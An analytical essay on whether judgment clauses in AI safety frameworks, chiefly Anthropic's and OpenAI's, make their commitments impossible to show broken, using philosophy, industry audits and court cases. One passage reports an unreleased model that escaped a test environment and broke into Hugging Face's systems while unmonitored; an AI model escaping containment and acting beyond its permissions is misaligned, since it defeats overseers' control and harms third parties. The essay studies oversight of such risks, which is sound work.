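# Whether judgment-based AI risk determinations make safety commitments unfalsifiable

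## What is a judgment-based commitment, and what would make it unfalsifiable?

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its own models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these documents focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models.

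The first framework appeared in September 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published one by the end of that year, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both belong. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. The research organisation METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), reported that four more companies had since signed and that twelve frameworks had been published. According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory agreed to state the thresholds at which it would itself deem a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below them.

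At the core of most frameworks is a conditional promise, known in the field as an if-then commitment. In Karnofsky's (2024) formula, once a model has some capability X, the company must have protections Y ready, and it will delay deployment if it needs to. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, the developer will tighten security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor its use in real time. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that companies and governments wanted to prepare for dangers that had not yet arrived without slowing development unnecessarily. A conditional promise suits that aim because it requires little until the condition is met.

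A commitment usually has two conditions, applied one after the other. The Frontier Model Forum describes a capability threshold, the point where a model could enable extreme harm if released without extra protection, and then a further threshold for whether the protected model is safe enough to release or train further. A company therefore has to make two risk determinations, one about the model and one about the safeguards. Few companies state the thresholds as numbers. METR notes that xAI and the coding start-up Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. According to the Forum, AI developers describe risk mostly in words because they have little history comparable to the failure rates that nuclear engineers can draw on.

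### Three ways to write the same promise

Suppose a company wants to promise a safeguard S, say a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens, for any model with a dangerous capability C, say the ability to guide a novice through making one. It could write the promise like this:

- Form A: if the model scores above a stated mark on a named test, we will apply S.
- Form B: if the model has C, we will apply S.
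- Form C: if we determine that the model has C, we will apply S.

To show a breach of A, someone needs to know the score and whether the filter is running. Both are on record, and even opponents would read them the same way.

A company breaches B if its model has C and it has not applied S. Whether this has happened is also a matter of fact, but establishing it requires argument. Test results, trials with real novices and incidents after release are all evidence about whether the model has C, but none of them settles it alone.

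Form C contains a judgment clause, wording that makes a duty depend on what the company concludes. The company breaches the commitment if it concludes that the model has C and does not apply S. Whether the model actually has C does not affect whether there is a breach. To show one, a critic would need something like a memo, minutes or a published system card (the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards) recording the company's conclusion, along with evidence that the company then failed to act on it. Form C on its own does not oblige the company to reach a conclusion, so the framework needs a separate procedural commitment, such as a promise to decide before every release.

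Suppose the mark is 50%, the model scores 62%, and the company releases it without the filter. The release breaks A outright and is evidence of a breach of B. Under C, the company can reply that the test overstates the model's ability, perhaps because the questions leaked into the training data or because answering written questions is easier than working in a laboratory. It can then conclude that the model lacks C and that it has kept its promise.

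The company's reply might well be true. How strongly a score of 62% counts against the company under commitment B depends on how often models without capability C also score above 50%. Suppose that 90% of models with the capability would score above 50%, and that 20% of models without it would (these figures are also invented). An observer who began at even odds should then put the chance that this model has the capability at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If the company is right about the test, and 70% of models without the capability would also pass, the chance is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. The dispute under commitment B is therefore largely about whether 20% or 70% of models without the capability would pass. Outsiders could in principle estimate that figure by running the test on models that everybody agrees are too weak to be dangerous. Under commitment C, nobody has to settle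 the dispute, because the company's duty depends on its own answer, whether or not that answer is right.

The table sets out four invented cases. In each of them the company releases the model without the safeguard.

| Score | Does the model have C? | What the company concludes | Form A | Form B | Form C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | Yes | It lacks C | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| 62% | No | It lacks C | Broken | Kept | Kept |
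| 45% | Yes | It lacks C | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| 62% | Yes | It has C | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Form A is imperfect because it requires a safeguard for a harmless model in the second case and lets a dangerous model through in the third, where the test missed the danger. It lets people agree on whether the company kept its word, but it doesn't ensure safety. B and C give the same verdict whenever the company's conclusion is correct, but they can differ when it is wrong. A company that mistakes a harmless model for a dangerous one and still leaves off the filter breaks C but keeps B. If it instead releases a dangerous model without the filter because it concluded the model was harmless, it breaks B but keeps C, and this is presumably the case in which the public would most want the promise to bind.

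### How a promise can be falsifiable

The word "falsifiable" comes from the philosophy of science. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Karl Popper (1957) asked what separates science from its imitations. He had once described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory's weakness was that it would have fitted every conceivable case. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a calculable amount, and photographs taken during an eclipse could have shown that it did not. Popper held that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. Testability also comes in degrees. Form C does forbid something (the last case in the table), but much less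 than the other two forms.

Popper also described how admirers rescue a theory after a failed prediction by reinterpreting it or adding an assumption, which saves the theory but lowers its scientific standing. A company that explains away a score of 62% appears to be doing the same, but sometimes the test really is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that Popper separated the logic of falsification from its practice and accepted that measurement error can produce a result that only appears to contradict a theory. His safeguard was that scientists should state beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. The invented company would therefore need to write down, before the test, what would show a score to be inflated, and then look for it.

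*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to AI companies through "verifiable claims", which it defines as falsifiable statements on whose likelihood evidence and arguments can bear. A claim must be precise enough that it could turn out wrong, but certainty is not required. Several of the claims the paper lists as typical of AI developers are promises. A developer that promises to evaluate the risks of publishing a system together with qualified third parties breaks its promise if it publishes without them. It is much harder to say what would break the broad promise that "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests".

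Calling a promise falsifiable is not straightforward, because a promise does not describe anything. Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife wrote, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys, so that the two lists are identical at the checkout. If both lists say "bacon" but the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing the word. The shopper cannot correct his that way, because his list was meant to guide what he bought. An assertion is like the detective's list, and a promise is like the shopper's.

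The philosopher J. L. Austin held that "I promise" is neither true nor false. Some later philosophers disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* records, but either way, "the company kept its promise" is an ordinary assertion that can be false. A falsifiable commitment, then, is one that some possible and observable conduct would breach. If the shopper's list had read "bacon, if you think we need it", he could have come home with pork chops without going against it, unless he had thought they needed bacon and left it on the shelf anyway.

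### Three faults under one word

Critics who call a safety commitment unfalsifiable may mean that it is empty, opaque or unenforced. A commitment is empty if no conduct would count as a breach, opaque if a breach is possible but outsiders could not detect it, and unenforced if outsiders could detect a breach but nothing would follow. Brundage and colleagues touch on all three in their criticism of AI ethics principles: it is often unclear what action a principle requires, outsiders are poorly placed to judge whether a company has acted on it, and they cannot hold the company to account when it has not. Elsewhere they write that claims about AI are often too vague to assess with the limited information that is public, which combines emptiness and opacity. The two are easy to confuse because outsiders detect no breach in either case.

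A promise that the company "may consider" pausing development is clearly empty, because the company can pause, continue or never consider the question without breaking it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports similar phrases in most frameworks' provisions on pausing. These phrases put the discretion in the "then" half of the conditional, whereas a judgment clause of form C puts it in the "if" half. Form C by itself is not strictly empty, but the critics argue that it is so close to empty that the difference does not matter.

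Opacity depends little on how precise the wording is. Form A is precise, but if the company never publishes the score of 62%, nobody outside will learn that it broke its promise. Form C is even harder to check, because an outsider would have to discover a conclusion that may exist only in internal documents or in a conversation. Existing frameworks already have this problem. Bengio and colleagues find that outside assessments of companies' compliance have so far been limited, which they attribute to most frameworks being recent, public information being scarce and the lack of standardised external audits.

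An outsider also has to know what the commitment was on the day in question, and companies revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and compared the changes with what each company had announced. When companies published accounts of their revisions, those accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict standard and 30% on a lenient one. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. A language model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the texts independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Even on the lenient standard, a reader who relied on the companies' announcements would often be checking conduct against a commitment that had since changed.

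In arms control, a commitment can be precise and observable and still go unenforced. Brundage and colleagues point out that some treaties provide for verification, which helps states see whether others comply, but that states themselves must then act on what they see. They cite the Syrian government, which used chemical weapons against civilians and faced minimal consequences, even though much of the world condemns such weapons. Similarly, if an AI company published its score of 62% and openly released the model without the filter, everyone could see that it had broken form A. If no regulator, customer or court acted, the company would face only some embarrassment.

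Each fault needs its own remedy, and fixing one can leave the others in place. Replacing form C with form A does not help an outsider who never sees the score. An empty commitment has no breaches for an auditor to find, even with access to every company file. Under form C, that access could help. The auditor might find a note in which the company's own testers concluded that the model had C, a week before its executives formally determined that it did not. Whether that note would prove a breach depends on whose conclusion the framework counts as the company's.

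## Where do current frameworks leave the decision to the company's judgment?

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what the company then develops or releases. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. If a tester at either company concluded that a model was dangerous, that conclusion would be useful evidence, but it would not be the determination on which the company's duties depend.

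Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at version 2, from April 15, 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds. OpenAI had also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, explaining how its practices line up with new laws in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

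### What a threshold means

Both companies describe most of their thresholds in words. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's nearest equivalent covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". To narrow these phrases, Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background, and OpenAI compares the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021.

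With those details, a critic could design a trial in which one group of novices uses the model and another uses only the older tools. But neither framework sets a numerical threshold for a meaningful difference between the groups. If 15% of the novices with the model completed the task, compared with 10% of those with only the older tools (invented figures), one reader could call the difference meaningful and another could call it small.

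Some of the definitions are more exact. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One version of its highest threshold for AI self-improvement requires a model to produce a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also includes figures for cost and speed.

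A company first has to decide which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI considers tracking a capability if it could lead to a severe harm that is plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Even when OpenAI determines that the risk is real, tracking is optional, since it "may decide" to track the capability. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit the criteria and removed it from the framework. It also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of research topics, reasoning in part that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. These choices may be sensible, but they leave OpenAI with no threshold to cross in either area.

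Anthropic also does not commit to meeting the standards tied to its thresholds. The thresholds appear in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, and a separate column gives Anthropic's own plans. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. For known weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as the ones it already uses. For models that might sabotage the company's work, it mainly plans to report on their abilities, their tendencies and how it monitors them. Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard in both cases but does not guarantee it. It could therefore agree that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, fall short of the standard it recommends to everyone, and still keep its commitments.

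### Whether a model has crossed it

Anthropic's wording is almost entirely form C. The company will treat the automated-research threshold as met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds, and a model is "highly capable" if "we conclude" that it crosses that threshold. Anthropic's promises to delay development and its duty to obtain outside review both depend on the "highly capable" label.

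OpenAI combines forms A and C. It first runs every model the framework covers through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores fixed beforehand. The Safety Advisory Group then reads a report of the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. The decision "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence on how reliable the tests are.

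A high score therefore starts an inquiry but does not decide its outcome. The framework mentions a finding of "not crossed" only for models that scored below the marks, which suggests that the group should not clear a model immediately after a high score. But it introduces the group's options with "can include", so doing so would not clearly breach the framework.

Judgment of this kind does not always favour the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it now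 believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, although it could have kept gathering evidence if it had wanted only to avoid its duties.

In the same period, OpenAI also badly misjudged another of its unreleased models, which escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This estimate may have been informal and not a determination under the framework, but it had the same effect, because it decided whether a safeguard was on.

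The Astra case also shows that a duty can depend on how confident the company says it is. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. It must also apply extra safeguards during the development of models it forecasts will become Critical. The framework does not specify how likely the capability must be to count as forecast, or whether being unable to rule it out is enough. OpenAI acted cautiously under that uncertainty, but it is hard to identify a provision that a less cautious company would have violated.

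When Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its automated-research threshold, it acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 regardless of its decision on the threshold. Deciding whether a new model clearly exceeds an old one still takes judgment, but it is much easier than deciding whether the model could replace a research staff.

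### Whether the safeguards are enough

OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability, the level below Critical, until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group considers what the model can do, how someone could cause harm with it, how well the safeguards work and what other developers have released. If the group is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, it can recommend release. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

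That seems right about the published text, but OpenAI's internal process is stricter than the word "sufficiently" suggests. Staff have to choose a way of measuring how well each safeguard works and an "efficacy threshold" for it. If they wrote down before testing that a filter must stop 99% of dangerous requests, and it stopped 95%, the result would count against release in much the same way as a score under form A. But the framework does not contain these values. OpenAI chooses them for each deployment, describes its published examples of safeguards as illustrative, and reserves the right to redact or summarise what it discloses, so outsiders may never learn what the filter had to achieve.

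Anthropic has partly replaced the question of sufficiency with a weighing of risks and benefits. Its Risk Report, a periodic published assessment of the overall risk from its models, must explain "whether, and if so why" the company believes that the benefits justify the risks. Internal experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make their decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in choosing the board, normally receive the report after those two have approved it.

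Except in a few situations involving competitors, Anthropic's policy sets no maximum level of risk. The company could publish a report concluding that its models pose a serious danger, argue that the benefits are greater, and continue without breaking any commitment. It does promise to acknowledge risks that are significant in absolute terms, even where it thinks it adds little to the danger from other companies' models. This makes Anthropic more likely to admit to a significant risk, but does not require it to stop after doing so.

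### Whether an exception applies

Both companies worry about being careful while a competitor is not. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

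The duty to announce the change looks like the easiest of these to enforce, since lowering the safeguards in secret would be a breach. However, OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the exception. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it weighs, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes other companies' released models and their safeguards. The group could therefore find weaker safeguards sufficient because similar models were already available, and nothing in the exception would clearly require OpenAI to announce that it had lowered its standard.

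Anthropic's version works the other way round, because facts about competitors switch on its strictest promises. It will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

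Suppose that Anthropic and two competitors are close to building highly capable models, and that one competitor has poor safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not alone in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures. Yet the public might most want somebody to slow down in this kind of race. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that commits it to very little.

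Even in the first situation, the duty to delay lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. To prove a breach, a critic would have to show that Anthropic had concluded its model was highly capable, had clear evidence about its competitors, and still believed it had that lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its "best judgment".

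Anthropic might justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose. If this argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The two executives then no longer make the final decision, but someone still has to judge whether the argument played a major role.

### Whether outsiders get to review the decision

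Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the public version. To count as significant, the redactions must remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. Outside researchers might be able to agree on whether a report meets that test, but it counts as significantly redacted only if it does so "in the judgment of the RSO, CEO, Board, or LTBT" (the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust).

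The word "or" means that any one of the four can make the finding, even if the executives disagree. The first condition has no such list. If Anthropic concludes that no model in the report is highly capable, this duty does not arise, however much it has removed. A change in April 2026 also gave the trust the power to request an external review of any Risk Report, even if the company has not crossed any threshold. Whether outsiders see the full reasoning may then depend on the trustees' willingness to ask.

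OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves more to the company's judgment. If OpenAI deems that a model warrants deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". A similar clause covers outside testing of safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinions. The company could comply with all three provisions and still release every model without any outside testing.

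In practice, OpenAI has gone further than its 2025 framework required. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* a pilot with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The public may learn a good deal from the pilot about how OpenAI makes its judgments, but OpenAI could end it without breaching the framework.

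### Who interprets the text

Someone has to apply the phrases quoted so far, and at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same officer approves development and deployment decisions, proposes changes to the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. An employee who thought Anthropic had misread a threshold could therefore find that the officer responsible for that interpretation had also approved the release.

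Anthropic's process for reporting suspected breaches includes some protections. Staff can report anonymously, and they can go to at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a complaint concerns that officer, staff must also be able to send it to a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated. If Anthropic determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board. It "may" also tell the public but does not have to.

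OpenAI gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This decision comes first, because a model outside the framework does not have to go through its tests. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. OpenAI limits its discretion by listing examples of what is covered, such as every frontier model it plans to release externally. Incremental updates are harder to judge, because the framework covers them only if their capability has increased unexpectedly and significantly.

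A company can also change policy text that it finds inconvenient or unclear. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. The July version answered a question that had come up about whether a model would cross the automated-research threshold if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic decided that it would not, and recorded the decision and its reasons in the changelog, which is better than settling the point in private. The board has to approve each change after consulting the trust, and Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. But the company can still learn how a rule would apply to its models before it decides what the rule should be.

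### The same pattern at twelve companies

This amount of discretion is normal in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for each score. The totals range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

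Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. The researchers found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This vagueness makes a company's judgments about its safeguards much harder to challenge. If a company promised to keep the yearly chance of some catastrophe below one in 100,000, a critic could argue that its safeguards left the chance at one in 1,000. If the company promised only to keep the risk acceptable, the critic would first have to show how much risk it was willing to accept.

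The researchers also found that it was often unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later without specifying them. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry if each company treats the others' weaker practices as the baseline. SaferAI's team accepts that discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain, but objects that it leaves outsiders little to assess until a risk has materialised. The team suggests that the frameworks currently work better for helping companies improve their own practice than for holding them to account.

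A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between the best practices and the median company is widest in governance, at 75% to 20%, compared with 39% to 17% in risk analysis and evaluation. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can copy governance from older industries but may still have to invent methods for analysing AI risk. If so, immature science is a better excuse for a vague threshold than for failing to name who decides whether a model has crossed it. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a role in detail.

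The researchers scored only documents, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgment. Their criteria build on a proposal from the same year by a group that included Siméon Campos of SaferAI's team. Someone who doubted that AI companies should copy nuclear operators would weight the criteria differently. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that predates the complete rewrite of February 2026. The finding that companies rarely define their risk tolerance probably depends least on the researchers' choices, because anyone can check a framework for the number.

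### Duties that do not wait for a judgment

Anthropic's policy also contains promises that the company could plainly break. The table lists some of them beside duties in the same document that apply only after the company makes a judgment.

| What Anthropic must do | What starts the duty |
|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | The calendar |
| Include internal models that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research | How it uses the model |
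| Share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Completion of the report |
| Disclose the existence of each redaction | Publication of the report |
| Publish an analysis of a newly released model's risks | Anthropic determines that the model is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has analysed publicly |
| Publish an analysis of an internal model's risks within 30 days | Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly |

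Anyone can easily check the first promise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, so the company will have missed its deadline if it has not published another by the end of February 2027. A report must also describe the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Outsiders cannot count the employees who received the full text, but those employees can. Anthropic has also promised to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments, in a review covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

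Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis of an internal model after determining that the model poses a much greater risk than earlier ones, but its policy sets no time limit for reaching that determination. If the company's researchers began to suspect such a risk in March and the company made its determination in June, the analysis would be due in July. Taking three months to decide would not break Anthropic's promise.

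When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It can therefore weaken the safeguard as long as it reports the change, generally in the next Risk Report. It also promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. If a former employee showed that Anthropic had switched off a filter in one reporting period and left this out of the next report, the company would have to argue that the change was not noteworthy, which would be a much narrower dispute than whether the model was dangerous.

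## Does "in our assessment" mean that a commitment can never be shown to be broken?

The argument against judgment clauses has four steps:

1. The company's duty begins only when it reaches a conclusion, such as that a model is dangerous.
2. Nobody else can reach that conclusion for it.
3. No outside standard determines when it must.
4. So nothing the company does would count as a breach.

Most critics make only part of this argument, and hardly any of them assert the last step outright.

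### What the critics claim

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comes closest to making the whole argument in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy had replaced firm barriers to releasing a model with "reasonable-to-us arguments". In a second post two days later, he wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what a good argument is. If a company only has to convince itself that a model is safe, he added, it can always do so when the release matters enough to it.

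Mowshowitz concludes that outsiders have to trust Anthropic and that promises of this kind cannot be enforced. This is a weaker claim than saying that nobody could ever show a breach. He thinks some parts of the policy matter, including the regular Risk Reports and the decisions that need the board's approval. He also grants that a government with the power to judge companies' arguments could abuse that power.

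Others focus on who decides whether a company has kept its commitments. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), objects that companies write their own rules and judge their own performance, and that no independent body settles disputes about a framework before a model's release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly finds no forum in which developers must justify their safety decisions. But Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which keeps a public record of what it considers violations of these frameworks, and keeping that record would make little sense if no violation could be shown.

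Collman, Rogero and Brewer address the missing standard in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as its authors' own opinion. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating probabilities.

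Collman and colleagues complain that the frameworks leave out judgment words, which is almost the reverse of the usual complaint. When they quote sentences from the frameworks, they insert in braces the words they think are missing. For example, they added "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its baseline protections were appropriate for all its current models. They worry that a company can fail to detect a danger, and that a sentence written as plain fact hides this possibility. They would therefore presumably prefer "in our assessment" to a bare assertion, but they also want the company to attach numbers that others can criticise.

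Numerical estimates would help because events can provide evidence against them. Suppose a company puts the chance of a serious misuse incident at 1% a year, and incidents occur in two of the next three years. If the years are independent, the probability of that outcome under the company's estimate was about 0.03%. If the company had written only that the risk was "low", it would be much harder to show that it had been wrong. Nobody wants to test estimates of catastrophe this way, but a company could make similar forecasts about smaller incidents.

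Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make the most sweeping claim in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They sort the framework's provisions into those that allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and conclude that it demands no risk evaluations. However, they count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they point out that the framework is just a PDF file. By that standard, hardly any written promise would count as a demand. They show that nothing in the framework forces OpenAI to comply, but OpenAI could still break the commitments in it.

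*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* claims only that vague commitments make it "difficult" to determine whether a company has kept them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, went further in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said he could no longer accuse anyone at Anthropic of breaking a commitment, because the company had made clear that its policy was open to revision. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, suggested the wording "committed to under this policy" instead. Answering a different critic, Thomas wrote that the company does abide by its published policies and that people should criticise it loudly if it fails to. Habryka's objection would apply equally to a precise promise, since a company can change a threshold from 50% to 70% as easily as it can change a vague phrase.

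### When an opinion is false

Courts have long had to decide when somebody can be held to a statement that begins with "we believe". The U.S. Supreme Court faced a comparable question in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, sold shares to the public. In the registration statement that the law requires for such sales, it wrote that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers.

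Pension funds that had bought the shares sued as well. They relied on a statute that makes a company liable if its registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or omits a fact that readers need to avoid being misled. The funds argued that Omnicare's opinion was untrue because the company had broken the law.

The court rejected that argument. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor has just released a better one. Her statement is false, but if she had said only that she *believes* this, her statement would be true, because she does believe it.

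Her opinion could still contain a false statement of fact if she didn't believe it, or if she supported it with an untrue claim, such as that her company uses a patented technology its competitors lack.

Omnicare argued that a sincere opinion could never mislead anyone, and the court rejected that too. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" would expect the company to have looked into the law with some seriousness. If it had never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers had advised the opposite, leaving this out could mislead them even if the company was sincere. Otherwise, Kagan wrote, companies could put "magic words" like "we believe" in front of nearly any conclusion and escape liability.

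Under the ruling, a company would not mislead anyone by leaving out one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved. Nor can investors win just by arguing that an opinion was unreasonable. They have to identify particular facts about what the company knew, or how it formed its view, that make the statement misleading. SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions* notes that the majority never used the phrase "reasonable basis", which appears six times in Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion.

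### When a buyer is satisfied

Omnicare was describing its conduct, whereas a safety commitment is a promise. A closer parallel is the satisfaction clause in contract law, which makes one side's duty depend on whether that side is satisfied with something.

In the California Supreme Court case *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), the developer Peter Mattei had agreed to buy land next to his planned shopping centre. He had to complete the purchase only if a property firm obtained leases for the centre that were "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller, Amelia Hopper, backed out. She argued, much as the critics do, that Mattei could always call the leases unsatisfactory, so he had promised nothing and the contract was "illusory". The trial court agreed with her.

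The California Supreme Court reversed the decision. It reasoned that Mattei could reject the leases only if he was genuinely dissatisfied with them, not because he had changed his mind about buying the land. The court held that this duty to judge honestly was enough to make his promise real.

The court distinguished two tests. If satisfaction depends on commercial quality or mechanical performance, the test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied, so a buyer has to pay for a pump that works perfectly even if he sincerely dislikes it. If satisfaction depends on taste or judgment, the person only has to be honest, so someone who commissions a portrait under a satisfaction clause can refuse to pay if he honestly dislikes it, even if everyone else admires it.

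The court chose the honesty test for Mattei's leases because he had to weigh so many factors, including the rents, the length of the leases and the tenants' finances. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen sounds like a question about mechanical performance, which would call for the reasonableness test. But the more factors an AI company says it weighs, the more its determination resembles Mattei's judgment of the leases, and the harder it is to argue for that more demanding test. Google DeepMind, for example, says that it assesses risk "holistically".

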